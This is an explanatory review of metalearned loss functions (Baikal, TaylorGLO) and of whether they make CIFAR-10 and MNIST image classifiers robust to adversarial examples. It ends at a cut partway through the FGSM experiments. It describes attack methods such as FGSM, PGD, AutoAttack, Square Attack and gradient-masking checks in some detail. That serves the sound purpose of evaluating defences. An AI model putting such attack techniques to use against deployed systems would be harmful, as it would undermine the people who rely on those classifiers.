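# Metalearned loss functions and robustness to adversarial examples

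## Adversarial examples, loss functions and how robustness is measured

A loss function is the formula that scores a neural network's answers during training, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower that score. People usually choose a standard formula, but a metalearned loss function comes from an automatic search that trains networks with many candidate formulas and keeps the ones that work best. Some of these losses reduce overfitting, which occurs when a network fits its training examples too closely and then does worse on new ones. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020) argue in *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* that the same mechanism also makes networks robust against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

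That second claim is hard to test. Networks often look robust only because the attacks on them were weak. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect", and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluation.

### Logits, cross-entropy and overconfidence

An image classifier turns pixel values into one raw score per class. Researchers call these scores logits. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

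pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, depends only on the target probability p, which is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is −log p, where log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a network with three classes receives a photograph of a cat and produces logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, so the probabilities are roughly 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The loss is −log 0.705, or about 0.35.

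Multiplying every logit by ten keeps the classes in the same order, so the network's decision stays the same on this image and every other. But the target probability rises to 0.99995 and the loss falls to about 0.00005. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so once a network classifies its training images correctly, training can keep lowering the loss just by inflating the logits. Inflated logits increase the loss on images that the network gets wrong. If the animal was really a dog, the loss is 1.35 with the original logits and 10 with the inflated ones. Such a network is overconfident, and Gonzalez and Miikkulainen credit their evolved losses with preventing this.

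The multiplication didn't move the boundary in image space where the answer changes from cat to dog. A loss that keeps confidence low may also push that boundary further from the images, but it doesn't necessarily, and finding out whether it has requires an attack or a proof.

### The worst-case risk, and why nobody can compute it

An adversarial example for an image x with correct label y is a second image x′ that lies close to x and that the network misclassifies. The usual yardstick for "close" is the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may alter every pixel at once, each by no more than the perturbation budget ε, so the allowed images fill a small box around x (mathematicians call it the L-infinity ball). Carlini and colleagues give the worst-case risk as

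average over (x, y) of the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in the box around x,

where f is the network and L the loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise this same quantity.

The natural choice of L for measuring robustness is the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is then the share of images for which at least one allowed change produces an error. One minus that share is the true robust accuracy.

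Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by up to 8, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can hardly see this change. Carlini and colleagues note that most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at a budget of 0.2 on the same scale.

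An attacker cannot test every allowed image, even at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 settings, so the number of candidate images has about 3,780 digits. The attacker has to search instead, and *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (Xia, Li and Li, 2021) distinguishes two compromises in that search. First, the 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere and gives no useful gradient, so the attacker maximises a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. The image that maximises the substitute might not be one that the network gets wrong. Second, the substitute has many local maxima within the allowed range, and no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find the highest.

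Both compromises can make a model look more robust than it is. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because it may have missed one. Reported robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can lower it but not raise it.

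A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no image in the box fools the network. Such proofs exist for some specially built networks, but *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) reports that certified defences were not yet as robust as adversarial training. Occasionally the lower and upper bounds are close. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and the best attack in a large comparison reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Nearly all the networks relevant here have only an upper bound.

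### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the simplest attack in wide use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (training uses the gradient with respect to the weights), keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

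x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

FGSM works because many tiny changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average size a, the attack shifts the score by ε·a·n. If the gap of 1 between cat and dog in the example above were a weighted sum of 3,072 values with weights of average size 0.02, a budget of 0.031 would shift it by about 1.9, more than enough to change the label from cat to dog. For logistic regression, a purely linear two-class model, FGSM finds the worst allowed input exactly. On deep networks it is an approximation, but often a good enough one. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also reported that generic regularisation such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave no significant protection. This gives some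 reason to doubt that reducing overfitting also improves robustness.

Researchers disagree about how linear deep networks are. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. If the slope changes along the FGSM direction, a single long step based on the starting slope can easily miss an adversarial example.

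Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It runs like this:

1. Start at x, or at a random point in the box around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move each pixel a small distance along its sign.
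3. Project back: clip any pixel that has left the box, or the valid range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat, often from several random starting points.

Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

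Robustness evaluations that rely on projected gradient descent (PGD) can be too optimistic. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings, which removes the need for tuning and the risk of weakening the attacks by tuning them badly.

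The first attack is Auto-PGD (APGD) on cross-entropy, with 100 steps. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found.

The second attack also uses APGD, but it maximizes a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). This is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, divided by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, with the sign reversed. For the cat, that gives −(2 − 1)/(2 − (−1)) = −1/3. Multiplying all the logits by ten still gives −1/3, so inflated logits don't affect the attack. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class at a time, for nine classes in turn. The choice of loss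 matters more than APGD's improved steps. Over 43 networks, APGD on cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, against 54.84% for the best ordinary PGD, while APGD on the untargeted DLR left 48.53%.

FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that causes an error by repeatedly treating the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, checks the network's scores, and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

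Croce and Hein's results for three published CIFAR-10 defences show why one attack isn't enough to measure robustness. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, Atzmon and colleagues (2019) trained a network by controlling the position of its decision boundary, and Xiao and colleagues (2020) used a discontinuous activation function. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly at a budget of about 0.031.

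| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Boundary control | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Discontinuous activation | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Testing the second network with APGD on cross-entropy alone would have made it look almost immune. Across 49 networks, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally published in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. AutoAttack has since become the default. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) call it the community standard in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* and run it with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

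### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The second network is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail because the gradients are uninformative, although adversarial examples still exist. The cause was large logits. The gradient of cross-entropy contains the factor p − 1, and when p gets close enough to 1, computer arithmetic rounds the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying the cat's logits by a hundred has this effect. FGSM and PGD need only the sign of each gradient entry, so they can use tiny gradients but not exact zeros. Croce and Hein found that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, made PGD far more effective.

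This matters for metalearned losses because a loss that changes how confident a network becomes also changes the gradients available to an attacker, which could make attacks more or less effective. Lower confidence can keep cross-entropy gradients from vanishing, so an attack may work better on the new network than on an overconfident baseline. An attack that maximizes the metalearned loss itself can go in the wrong direction if that loss rises again as p approaches 1, because increasing the loss from a confident correct answer then makes the network more confident in that answer.

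Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe other causes, including operations that have no usable derivative and randomness inside the network, and they found such effects in seven of the nine defences they examined. They also list symptoms that anyone can check for:

- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks. A many-step attack has all the freedom of a one-step attack and more, so if FGSM does more damage than PGD, the PGD run has probably got stuck.
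- Black-box attacks, which see only the network's outputs, beat white-box attacks, which have full access to the weights. In the table, Square Attack cuts the third network to 20.44% while the better of the two APGD attacks stops at 32.34%.
- Accuracy stays above chance at very large budgets. With ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no ten-class network can honestly score above about 10% on a balanced test set.
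- Random sampling within the box finds adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed.
- A larger budget does not bring the attacker more success.

Passing all five checks does not prove that the gradients are sound. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the symptoms may not cover every case.

Evaluators are therefore expected to use adaptive attacks, which they design against the particular defence under test. An ordinary attack relies on assumptions that held for earlier networks. An adaptive attacker knows exactly how the defence works, considers why existing attacks might fail on it, and changes them accordingly. In most of the cases in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), this meant constructing a better loss, choosing a method to optimise it, and repeating the process using what the last attempt had revealed. For a network trained with an unusual loss,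 the obvious first step is to attack it using a different loss. AutoAttack covers part of this by using two losses, but it is a fixed procedure, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test.

Carlini and colleagues provide a checklist for evaluating defences. An evaluator should state what the attacker knows and may change, report accuracy without any attack, and plot accuracy against the perturbation budget. The attack should run until doubling the number of steps makes no difference, which generally takes 100 to 1,000 steps at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They also recommend at least one gradient-free attack and a transfer attack, in which adversarial examples made on a similar network are tried on the defended one. No evaluation should rely on FGSM alone, because it was never intended as a strong test of robustness. They add that a useless defence could still pass every item on the list.

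In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network built from coupled oscillators. The network never trains on attacked images, which is also usual with a metalearned loss. Because its starting state is random, they used the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, which averages gradients over repeated runs. They also used PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, Square Attack, and transfer attacks from another network. An ordinary network in the same comparison had almost no robustness.

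### Learning a loss, and the other meanings of "robust"

Two points support searching for a loss function. *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization* (2020) points out that people mostly use a standard loss without justification, and Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, adds that handcrafted losses are a small fraction of the possible ones.

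Raymond describes metalearning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. The inner loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's weights to minimise a fixed candidate loss on the training images. The outer loop scores the trained network by another measure, typically accuracy on validation images not used in training, and uses the scores to generate better candidates. It searches for the loss parameters φ that give the best-scoring θ*(φ), the weights produced by training with loss φ. Each candidate requires a training run, so Gonzalez and Miikkulainen train each network only partway before scoring it.

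If the outer score is accuracy on unaltered images, the search does not select for robustness, and any that appears is a side effect. If the score is accuracy under FGSM, the search favours any loss that defeats FGSM, including one that masks gradients. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence with the same attack that was used to develop it, and that warning applies here. Attackers can also search for loss functions. Xia and colleagues evolved losses for attacking networks instead of training them, and the best of these lowered the measured accuracy of ten adversarially trained networks by a further 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points compared with the best handcrafted attack losses.

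In this literature, "robust" often means tolerant of wrong labels in the training data. Gao and colleagues' 2021 paper on learned losses, *Searching for Robustness: Loss Learning for Noisy Classification Tasks*, uses the word this way, as does *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026). *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) defines a loss as noise-tolerant if the weights that minimise it on the mislabelled data also minimise it on the clean data, a definition that doesn't involve any change to the input.

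Robustness to wrong labels also works by a different mechanism from robustness to adversarial examples. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the predicted probability of the labelled class goes to zero, so a cat photograph labelled "ship" can have a very large effect on the weights. *Learning Adaptive Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) explains that mean absolute error resists bad labels better because it suppresses such large loss values. That helps when some training labels are wrong, but an adversarial example is encountered after training and has altered pixels and a correct label.

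A third meaning of robustness is good performance on new or shifted data, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen use the word this way in their introduction, where regularisation helps a network "perform robustly on unseen data", although their abstract uses it for adversarial attacks. Shifted data tests the average case, which can miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a capable attacker would search for it deliberately. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their MNIST network on digits with random noise of ±0.25 on every pixel, the same size of change that FGSM makes, and the error rate under FGSM fell only from 89.4% to 86.2%.

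## Baikal and TaylorGLO: how evolved losses discourage overfitting

Cross-entropy keeps falling as a network inflates its logits, but the two evolved losses that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen analyse start to rise again past a certain confidence. This shape came from automated search rather than hand design, first in a search over formulas and later in one over polynomials.

### How genetic programming found Baikal

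The formula search is Genetic Loss-function Optimization, or GLO, which Gonzalez (2020), in *Improving Deep Learning Through Loss-Function Evolution*, describes in full. It uses genetic programming, a method that breeds formulas by selection, recombination and random mutation. GLO writes each candidate loss as a tree. The leaves hold the label, the predicted probability, 1 or −1, and the inner nodes hold addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, logarithm, square or square root. Cross-entropy is one small tree in this space. The search runs like this:

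1. Generate random trees, at most two levels deep.
2. Train a small convolutional network on MNIST with each tree as its loss. Stop after 2,000 steps, a tenth of a full run, and score the tree by accuracy on validation images.
3. Give a score of zero to any tree that lacks the label or the prediction, or that causes numerical errors.
4. Carry the six best trees over unchanged. Fill the rest of the next generation from parents chosen in proportion to their scores, swapping random branches between 80% of the pairs and mutating nodes with a probability of 5%.
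5. Repeat for up to 100 generations.

The winner was

L = (1/n) Σₖ (−log pₖ + yₖ/pₖ),

where n is the number of classes, pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gonzalez named it Baikal because its graph resembles the bed of Lake Baikal.

The label is zero for every wrong class, which removes the fraction but leaves the logarithm. The loss multiplied by n is therefore 1/p − log p, plus −log pₖ for each wrong class. The terms in p fall as p rises, much as cross-entropy does. The wrong-class terms have no counterpart in cross-entropy, and they grow without limit as any wrong class's probability approaches zero.

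For the earlier photograph of a cat, with logits of 2, 1 and −1, multiplying the logits by ten cut the cross-entropy from 0.35 to about 0.00005. The same change raises the Baikal loss from about 2.15 to 13.67, because the network now gives "dog" and "ship" almost no probability.

A second search tuned the coefficients in the formula and produced a variant that Gonzalez calls BaikalCMA. Across ten MNIST networks fully trained with each loss, average test accuracy was 98.99% with cross-entropy, 99.33% with Baikal and 99.47% with BaikalCMA. MNIST is an easy dataset, but BaikalCMA's error rate was almost half that of cross-entropy. When Gonzalez applied Baikal to CIFAR-10 without further search, it beat cross-entropy at every training length tried, mostly because networks learned faster early on.

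Two observations support the idea that Baikal reduces overfitting. First, its advantage on MNIST grew as Gonzalez reduced the training set, as one would expect, since networks overfit more easily with fewer examples. Second, on test images, the output probabilities of a BaikalCMA network peaked well away from 0 and 1, while those of a cross-entropy network were concentrated near those values. The MNIST network already used dropout, so the new loss provided a benefit that dropout had not.

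GLO is wasteful, though. Most early trees cannot train a network, and swapping a single multiplication for a division can turn a good loss into a useless one. GLO also fixes the structure of the formula before tuning the coefficients, so it can miss a formula that works well only with the right coefficients.

### TaylorGLO: eight numbers instead of a tree

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multi-Variate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization*, replaced the tree with a Taylor polynomial, which approximates a smooth function near a chosen centre by a sum of powers. Their third-order polynomial in two variables, the label and the predicted probability, has twelve parameters, two for the centre and ten for the coefficients.

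Four of the ten terms contain no prediction. One is a constant and the other three are powers of the label alone, so they have no effect on the gradient. Dropping them leaves eight parameters:

L = −(1/n) Σₖ [θ₂u + ½θ₃u² + ⅙θ₄u³ + θ₅vu + ½θ₆vu² + ½θ₇v²u],

with u = pₖ − θ₁ and v = yₖ − θ₀.

Any choice of the eight numbers gives a smooth, finite loss, and changing them slightly changes the loss only slightly. TaylorGLO can therefore use a more efficient search method, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). CMA-ES searches with a probability distribution centered on its current best guess at the eight numbers, with a covariance matrix that sets how widely and in which directions to look. Each generation, it draws a batch of candidates from the distribution, scores them, moves the guess towards the better ones, and stretches or shrinks the distribution to match. TaylorGLO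 starts with all eight numbers at zero and draws 28 candidates per generation on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

The score is again validation accuracy after partial training, which works because networks that do well early usually do well at the end. Scoring this early also favors losses that help networks learn quickly. On MNIST, 200 training steps per candidate, less than half a pass through the data, were enough to find a loss that reached 99.46% accuracy after full training.

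With the standard 2,000 steps, TaylorGLO's best loss reached 99.51% accuracy, slightly above BaikalCMA. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen report that TaylorGLO needed 448 partial trainings, about 4% of GLO's 11,120. GLO's figure covers its complete run: 100 candidates over 100 generations, then 32 over 35 generations to tune the coefficients. But the 448 covers only 16 generations of 28 candidates, and the MNIST search ran for at least 60. Counting 60 generations gives 1,680 partial trainings, still only about 15% of GLO's total.

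On MNIST, TaylorGLO produced loss functions with a shallow minimum. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen plotted them for two classes and found that the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the target class is around 0.8, then rises as that probability approaches 1. Baikal has the same general shape, although it came from a search that represents losses completely differently.

TaylorGLO could not have reproduced cross-entropy, because a third-order polynomial approximates a logarithm poorly. Gonzalez trained AllCNN-C, a plain convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and got 84.51% accuracy with third-order approximations of cross-entropy, against 89.65% with cross-entropy itself. The evolved loss, also a third-order polynomial, reached 92.71%.

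### Which way each loss moves the target probability

To compare such different formulas, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen rewrite the training step so that the loss enters through a single coefficient per output. Ordinary gradient descent changes a weight w by −η·∂L/∂w, where η is the learning rate. The loss depends on w only through the output probabilities, so the chain rule gives

change in w = (η/n) Σₖ γₖ · ∂pₖ/∂w, where γₖ = −n · ∂L/∂pₖ.

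The coefficient γₖ measures how strongly the loss pushes output k upwards. Differentiating each formula gives:

- mean squared error: γₖ = 2(yₖ − pₖ)
- cross-entropy: γₖ = yₖ/pₖ
- Baikal: γₖ = 1/pₖ + yₖ/pₖ²

For TaylorGLO, γₖ is a quadratic in pₖ, with one set of coefficients for the correct class and another for the wrong classes.

A positive γ for some output doesn't mean that its probability will rise. The probabilities always sum to 1, so adding the same number to every γ has no effect, and only the differences matter. (One consequence is that TaylorGLO's eight parameters come down to at most four numbers that affect training with ordinary labels.)

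Suppose all the wrong classes have the same probability, and treat the logits as if training could move them freely. Differentiating the softmax then shows that the correct class's logit changes in proportion to

p(1 − p)(γ_correct − γ_wrong),

and that the wrong classes' logits move the opposite way. So the target probability rises when γ_correct is larger than γ_wrong and falls when it is smaller.

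For cross-entropy, the expression simplifies to 1 − p, which is positive for every p below 1. The pull weakens as the network grows more confident, but it never reverses. Mean squared error gives 2np(1 − p)²/(n − 1), which is also never negative. Baikal gives (1 − np²)/p, which changes sign. The table lists values of the three expressions for ten classes. Only the signs can be compared reliably between rows, because the learning rate can compensate for a difference in overall scale.

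| Loss | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Mean squared error | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Baikal | 9.00 | 0.33 | −3.00 | −7.89 | −8.89 |

The point where Baikal's push changes sign is also the minimum of the loss, and it's easy to find directly. With equal wrong-class probabilities,

nL = 1/p − log p − (n − 1) log((1 − p)/(n − 1)).

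Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

(n − 1)/(1 − p) = 1/p + 1/p² = (1 + p)/p².

Cross-multiplying turns this into (n − 1)p² = 1 − p², so np² = 1 and p = 1/√n.

This is a calculation from the published formula. Gonzalez gives only the two-class minimum, near 0.71, which agrees with 1/√2. The minimum is at 0.32 for ten classes and 0.10 for a hundred. Assuming equal wrong-class probabilities doesn't distort the result, because for any p the wrong-class part of the loss is lowest when those probabilities are equal. For BaikalCMA, the same method gives 0.77 for two classes, which also matches Gonzalez's figure, and 0.39 for ten.

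A target probability of 0.32 is enough to classify correctly, because each of the nine wrong classes gets only about 0.076. The correct class leads by a factor of about 4.2 (√n + 1 for n classes), or 1.43 in logits. The evolved loss stops pushing the lead higher at that point, whereas cross-entropy keeps decreasing as the lead grows.

How much an attacker must change the pixels depends on both the size of the lead and how steeply the logits change with the pixels. Baikal's minimum sets only the lead, so a smaller lead doesn't by itself make the network easier or harder to attack.

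Gonzalez and Miikkulainen combine the push and pull into a single measure of attraction towards zero training error, and plot it against the distance between p and 1. Cross-entropy and mean squared error produce attraction at every distance. Baikal and the TaylorGLO loss evolved for AllCNN-C pull the network towards zero error on images it has barely learned, and push it away from zero error on images it already classifies with confidence.

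The exact crossing points in these curves need correcting because one term in the derivation mistakenly changes sign between two lines. This error affects the final formula when there are more than two classes. For Baikal with ten classes, the printed formula puts the crossing at p = 0.26 instead of 0.32. For the AllCNN-C loss, the printed formula gives about 0.52, while the published coefficients with the sign corrected give about 0.11, barely above the 0.10 of a random guess.

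That 0.11 is doubtful. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen also measured attraction during training, for 500 random images per epoch. Cross-entropy pulled every image towards its correct label throughout. The TaylorGLO loss pulled strongly at first, but later it pushed most images away. By the printed formula, those images had target probabilities above roughly 0.5, which doesn't fit a loss with its minimum at 0.11. The derivation also drops the factors ½ and ⅙ from the polynomial, and if the coefficients came from the version with those factors, they would be wrong. The push away from high confidence appears under either reading, but the level at which it starts is much less certain for this loss than for Baikal.

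The plots of output probabilities support the same conclusion. On AllCNN-C, the main band of target probabilities was wider and further from 1 with TaylorGLO than with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also left a steady group of images with target probabilities near 0, which means the network confidently misclassified them. Gonzalez found no such group with TaylorGLO.

A good evolved loss doesn't have to push confident images away, however. In one experiment, Gonzalez attached two extra classifiers to the middle of AllCNN-C and evolved a separate loss for each of the three outputs. When training also used Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, the evolved loss for the main output attracted images at every confidence level, as cross-entropy does. That network reached 93.69%, the highest accuracy of any AllCNN-C variant in the dissertation. Gonzalez drew the curves for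 these losses with the same faulty formula, so this evidence is only suggestive. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen also prove that polynomial losses can regularise in another way, by reproducing label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly softened labels.

The same analysis produced a filter for the search. At the start of training, each of the n classes has a probability of about 1/n, and a usable loss has to raise the probability of the correct class. By Gonzalez and Miikkulainen's derivation, a TaylorGLO loss supposedly cannot train if γ_correct is less than (n − 1) times γ_wrong. The search gives such candidates a score of zero without training them. With this filter, which they call an invariant, accuracy rose from 92.71% to 92.90% on AllCNN-C and from 79.01% to 79.33% on AlexNet, an older convolutional network. The filter made no significant difference on Preactivation ResNet-20.

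This result has two problems. The condition doesn't follow from the learning rule, under which the correct class's probability rises whenever γ_correct exceeds γ_wrong. With ten classes, the filter rejects a loss with γ_correct = 101 and γ_wrong = 100, which would raise that probability, and accepts one with γ_correct = −400 and γ_wrong = −386, which would lower it. The searches with the filter also used 40 candidates per generation instead of 20, so the gains may come from trying more losses.

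### Accuracy on unaltered images

Gonzalez ran a separate TaylorGLO search for each combination of network and dataset, then trained ten networks with the best loss from that search and ten with cross-entropy. The table gives average test accuracy in percent. A difference counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | TaylorGLO | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
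| MNIST, small convolutional network | 98.99 | 99.51 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 76.38 | 79.01 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 89.65 | 92.71 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C with Cutout | 89.11 | 93.29 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.46 | 91.36 | No |
| CIFAR-10, Preactivation ResNet-20 | 91.53 | 91.69 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 16-8 | 95.28 | 95.58 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 28-5 | 95.56 | 95.48 | No |
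| SVHN, Wide ResNet 28-5 | 96.34 | 96.57 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 75.23 | 74.09 | Yes (worse) |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet with Cutout | 76.74 | 77.08 | Yes |

(SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.)

The large gains are on the older, plainer networks. Among the residual networks, whose shortcut connections carry signals past some layers, the best improvement in the table is 0.34 percentage points, and PyramidNet without Cutout lost more than a point. Wide ResNet 28-5 didn't improve on CIFAR-10 at all, which makes it useful in the adversarial tests, because any gain it shows under attack can't come from better accuracy on unaltered images.

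TaylorGLO's gain on AllCNN-C may not come entirely from reduced overfitting. Cutout usually reduces overfitting because the network sees a different version of each image every time, but adding it to AllCNN-C with cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 89.65% to 89.11%. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image onto another, lowered it to 87.49%. If overfitting had been the main problem, these methods should have helped. The extra classifiers, which help the training signal reach the early layers, raised accuracy with cross-entropy to 91.12%. Part of what TaylorGLO fixed may therefore have been slow or difficult training.

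Small training sets provide better evidence on this point. On MNIST, TaylorGLO's lead over cross-entropy grew as the training set shrank, as Baikal's had. In another test, with a tenth of the training images, ten TaylorGLO networks averaged 75.95%. Only four of the ten cross-entropy networks trained successfully, and those four averaged 65.21%. The two explanations still overlap here, because the six failed runs are a training problem rather than overfitting.

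A new loss can also change the effective learning rate. By the published definitions, with ten classes, Baikal's initial gradient on the correct class's logit is ten times as large as cross-entropy's, which could by itself explain some of the faster early learning. Gonzalez tested this explanation for TaylorGLO by training AllCNN-C with cross-entropy at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. Rates above the standard 0.01 gave slightly higher accuracy when training succeeded, but most of those runs failed, and none of the gains came close to three points. The learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the AllCNN-C result. However, the test covers only one network, and the evolved losses still had the advantage of a search fitted to each network and dataset, which cross-entropy did not. With 20 candidates per generation, a 50-generation search takes 1,000 partial trainings.

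Gonzalez and Miikkulainen noticed that wide networks gained more than deep, narrow ones, and suggested that evolved losses work best where gradients pass through fewer connections. The results for AlexNet and Wide ResNet 16-8 fit this explanation. But Wide ResNet 28-5 improved on SVHN and not on CIFAR-10, so the dataset matters too. The explanation also does little to account for any difference in gain between ResNet-20 and its preactivation version, which differ mainly in the order of their layers. Gonzalez concludes that there is no clear relationship between the type of architecture and the size of the gain. Many of these networks, especially PyramidNet, had also been tuned by hand to work well with cross-entropy, which leaves less for a new loss to improve.

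Baikal's 1/√n also makes the loss depend on the number of classes. A Baikal loss found on ten-class MNIST has its minimum at 0.32, but the same formula has its minimum at 0.10 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Gonzalez notes that a loss can behave differently when the number of classes changes, and suggests transforming it to compensate.

### Later learned losses

Raymond classes TaylorGLO as a "black box" method because it fixes the form of the loss in advance and produces a result that is hard to interpret. Raymond's alternative, Evolved Model-Agnostic Loss (EvoMAL), searches for readable formulas, as GLO did, but runs on ordinary hardware. Surveying the field in 2025, Raymond describes the results so far as preliminary. They show better final performance than handcrafted losses on a number of tasks, as well as faster convergence and less need for data.

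Raymond also questions whether a loss should stay the same throughout training. A network near the start of training needs a strong pull towards the correct labels, while one near the end may need protection from overconfidence, and a fixed formula has to handle both. Adaptive Loss Function Learning (AdaLFL) instead updates the loss alongside the network's weights. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen had proposed something similar for TaylorGLO, by giving the polynomial the current stage of training as an extra input.

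The patterns that Raymond found in the evolved formulas led to Sparse Label Smoothing Regularization, a handwritten form of label smoothing that is faster and uses less memory. If a simple method like this can do much of what the evolved losses do, existing tests of label smoothing under adversarial attack are also evidence about the robustness of the evolved losses.

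## The FGSM tests of TaylorGLO on CIFAR-10

The claim that evolved losses protect networks against adversarial examples rests on one set of experiments. Gonzalez trained four networks on CIFAR-10, attacked them with FGSM, and found that they were more accurate under attack when trained with TaylorGLO losses than with cross-entropy. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen report results for two of the four in their paper. FGSM is a weak attack, and Gonzalez does not state in either work which loss the attack maximised. If it was the evolved loss, the attack may have helped some of the networks instead of fooling them.

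### Four networks and three losses

The motivation for the test is that a TaylorGLO loss discourages overconfident, extreme outputs. Gonzalez expects this to make the network's activations vary more smoothly as the input changes, which should help the network cope with noise and damage, and perhaps, in the extreme case, with an attack.

Two of the networks were copies of AllCNN-C, one trained with Cutout and one without. The other two were Wide ResNets, in the 16-8 and 28-5 sizes. The paper keeps plain AllCNN-C and Wide ResNet 28-5. For each network, Gonzalez compared three losses:

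- cross-entropy
- a TaylorGLO loss evolved for accuracy on unaltered validation images
- a TaylorGLO loss evolved for accuracy on validation images under FGSM

Evolving a loss against FGSM required only a small change to the search. CMA-ES ranks candidates by a score without differentiating it, so the score can be any number, including accuracy under attack. The networks still trained on unaltered images, and the search used the attack only to score partly trained networks. This differs from adversarial training, where the network learns from attacked images directly.

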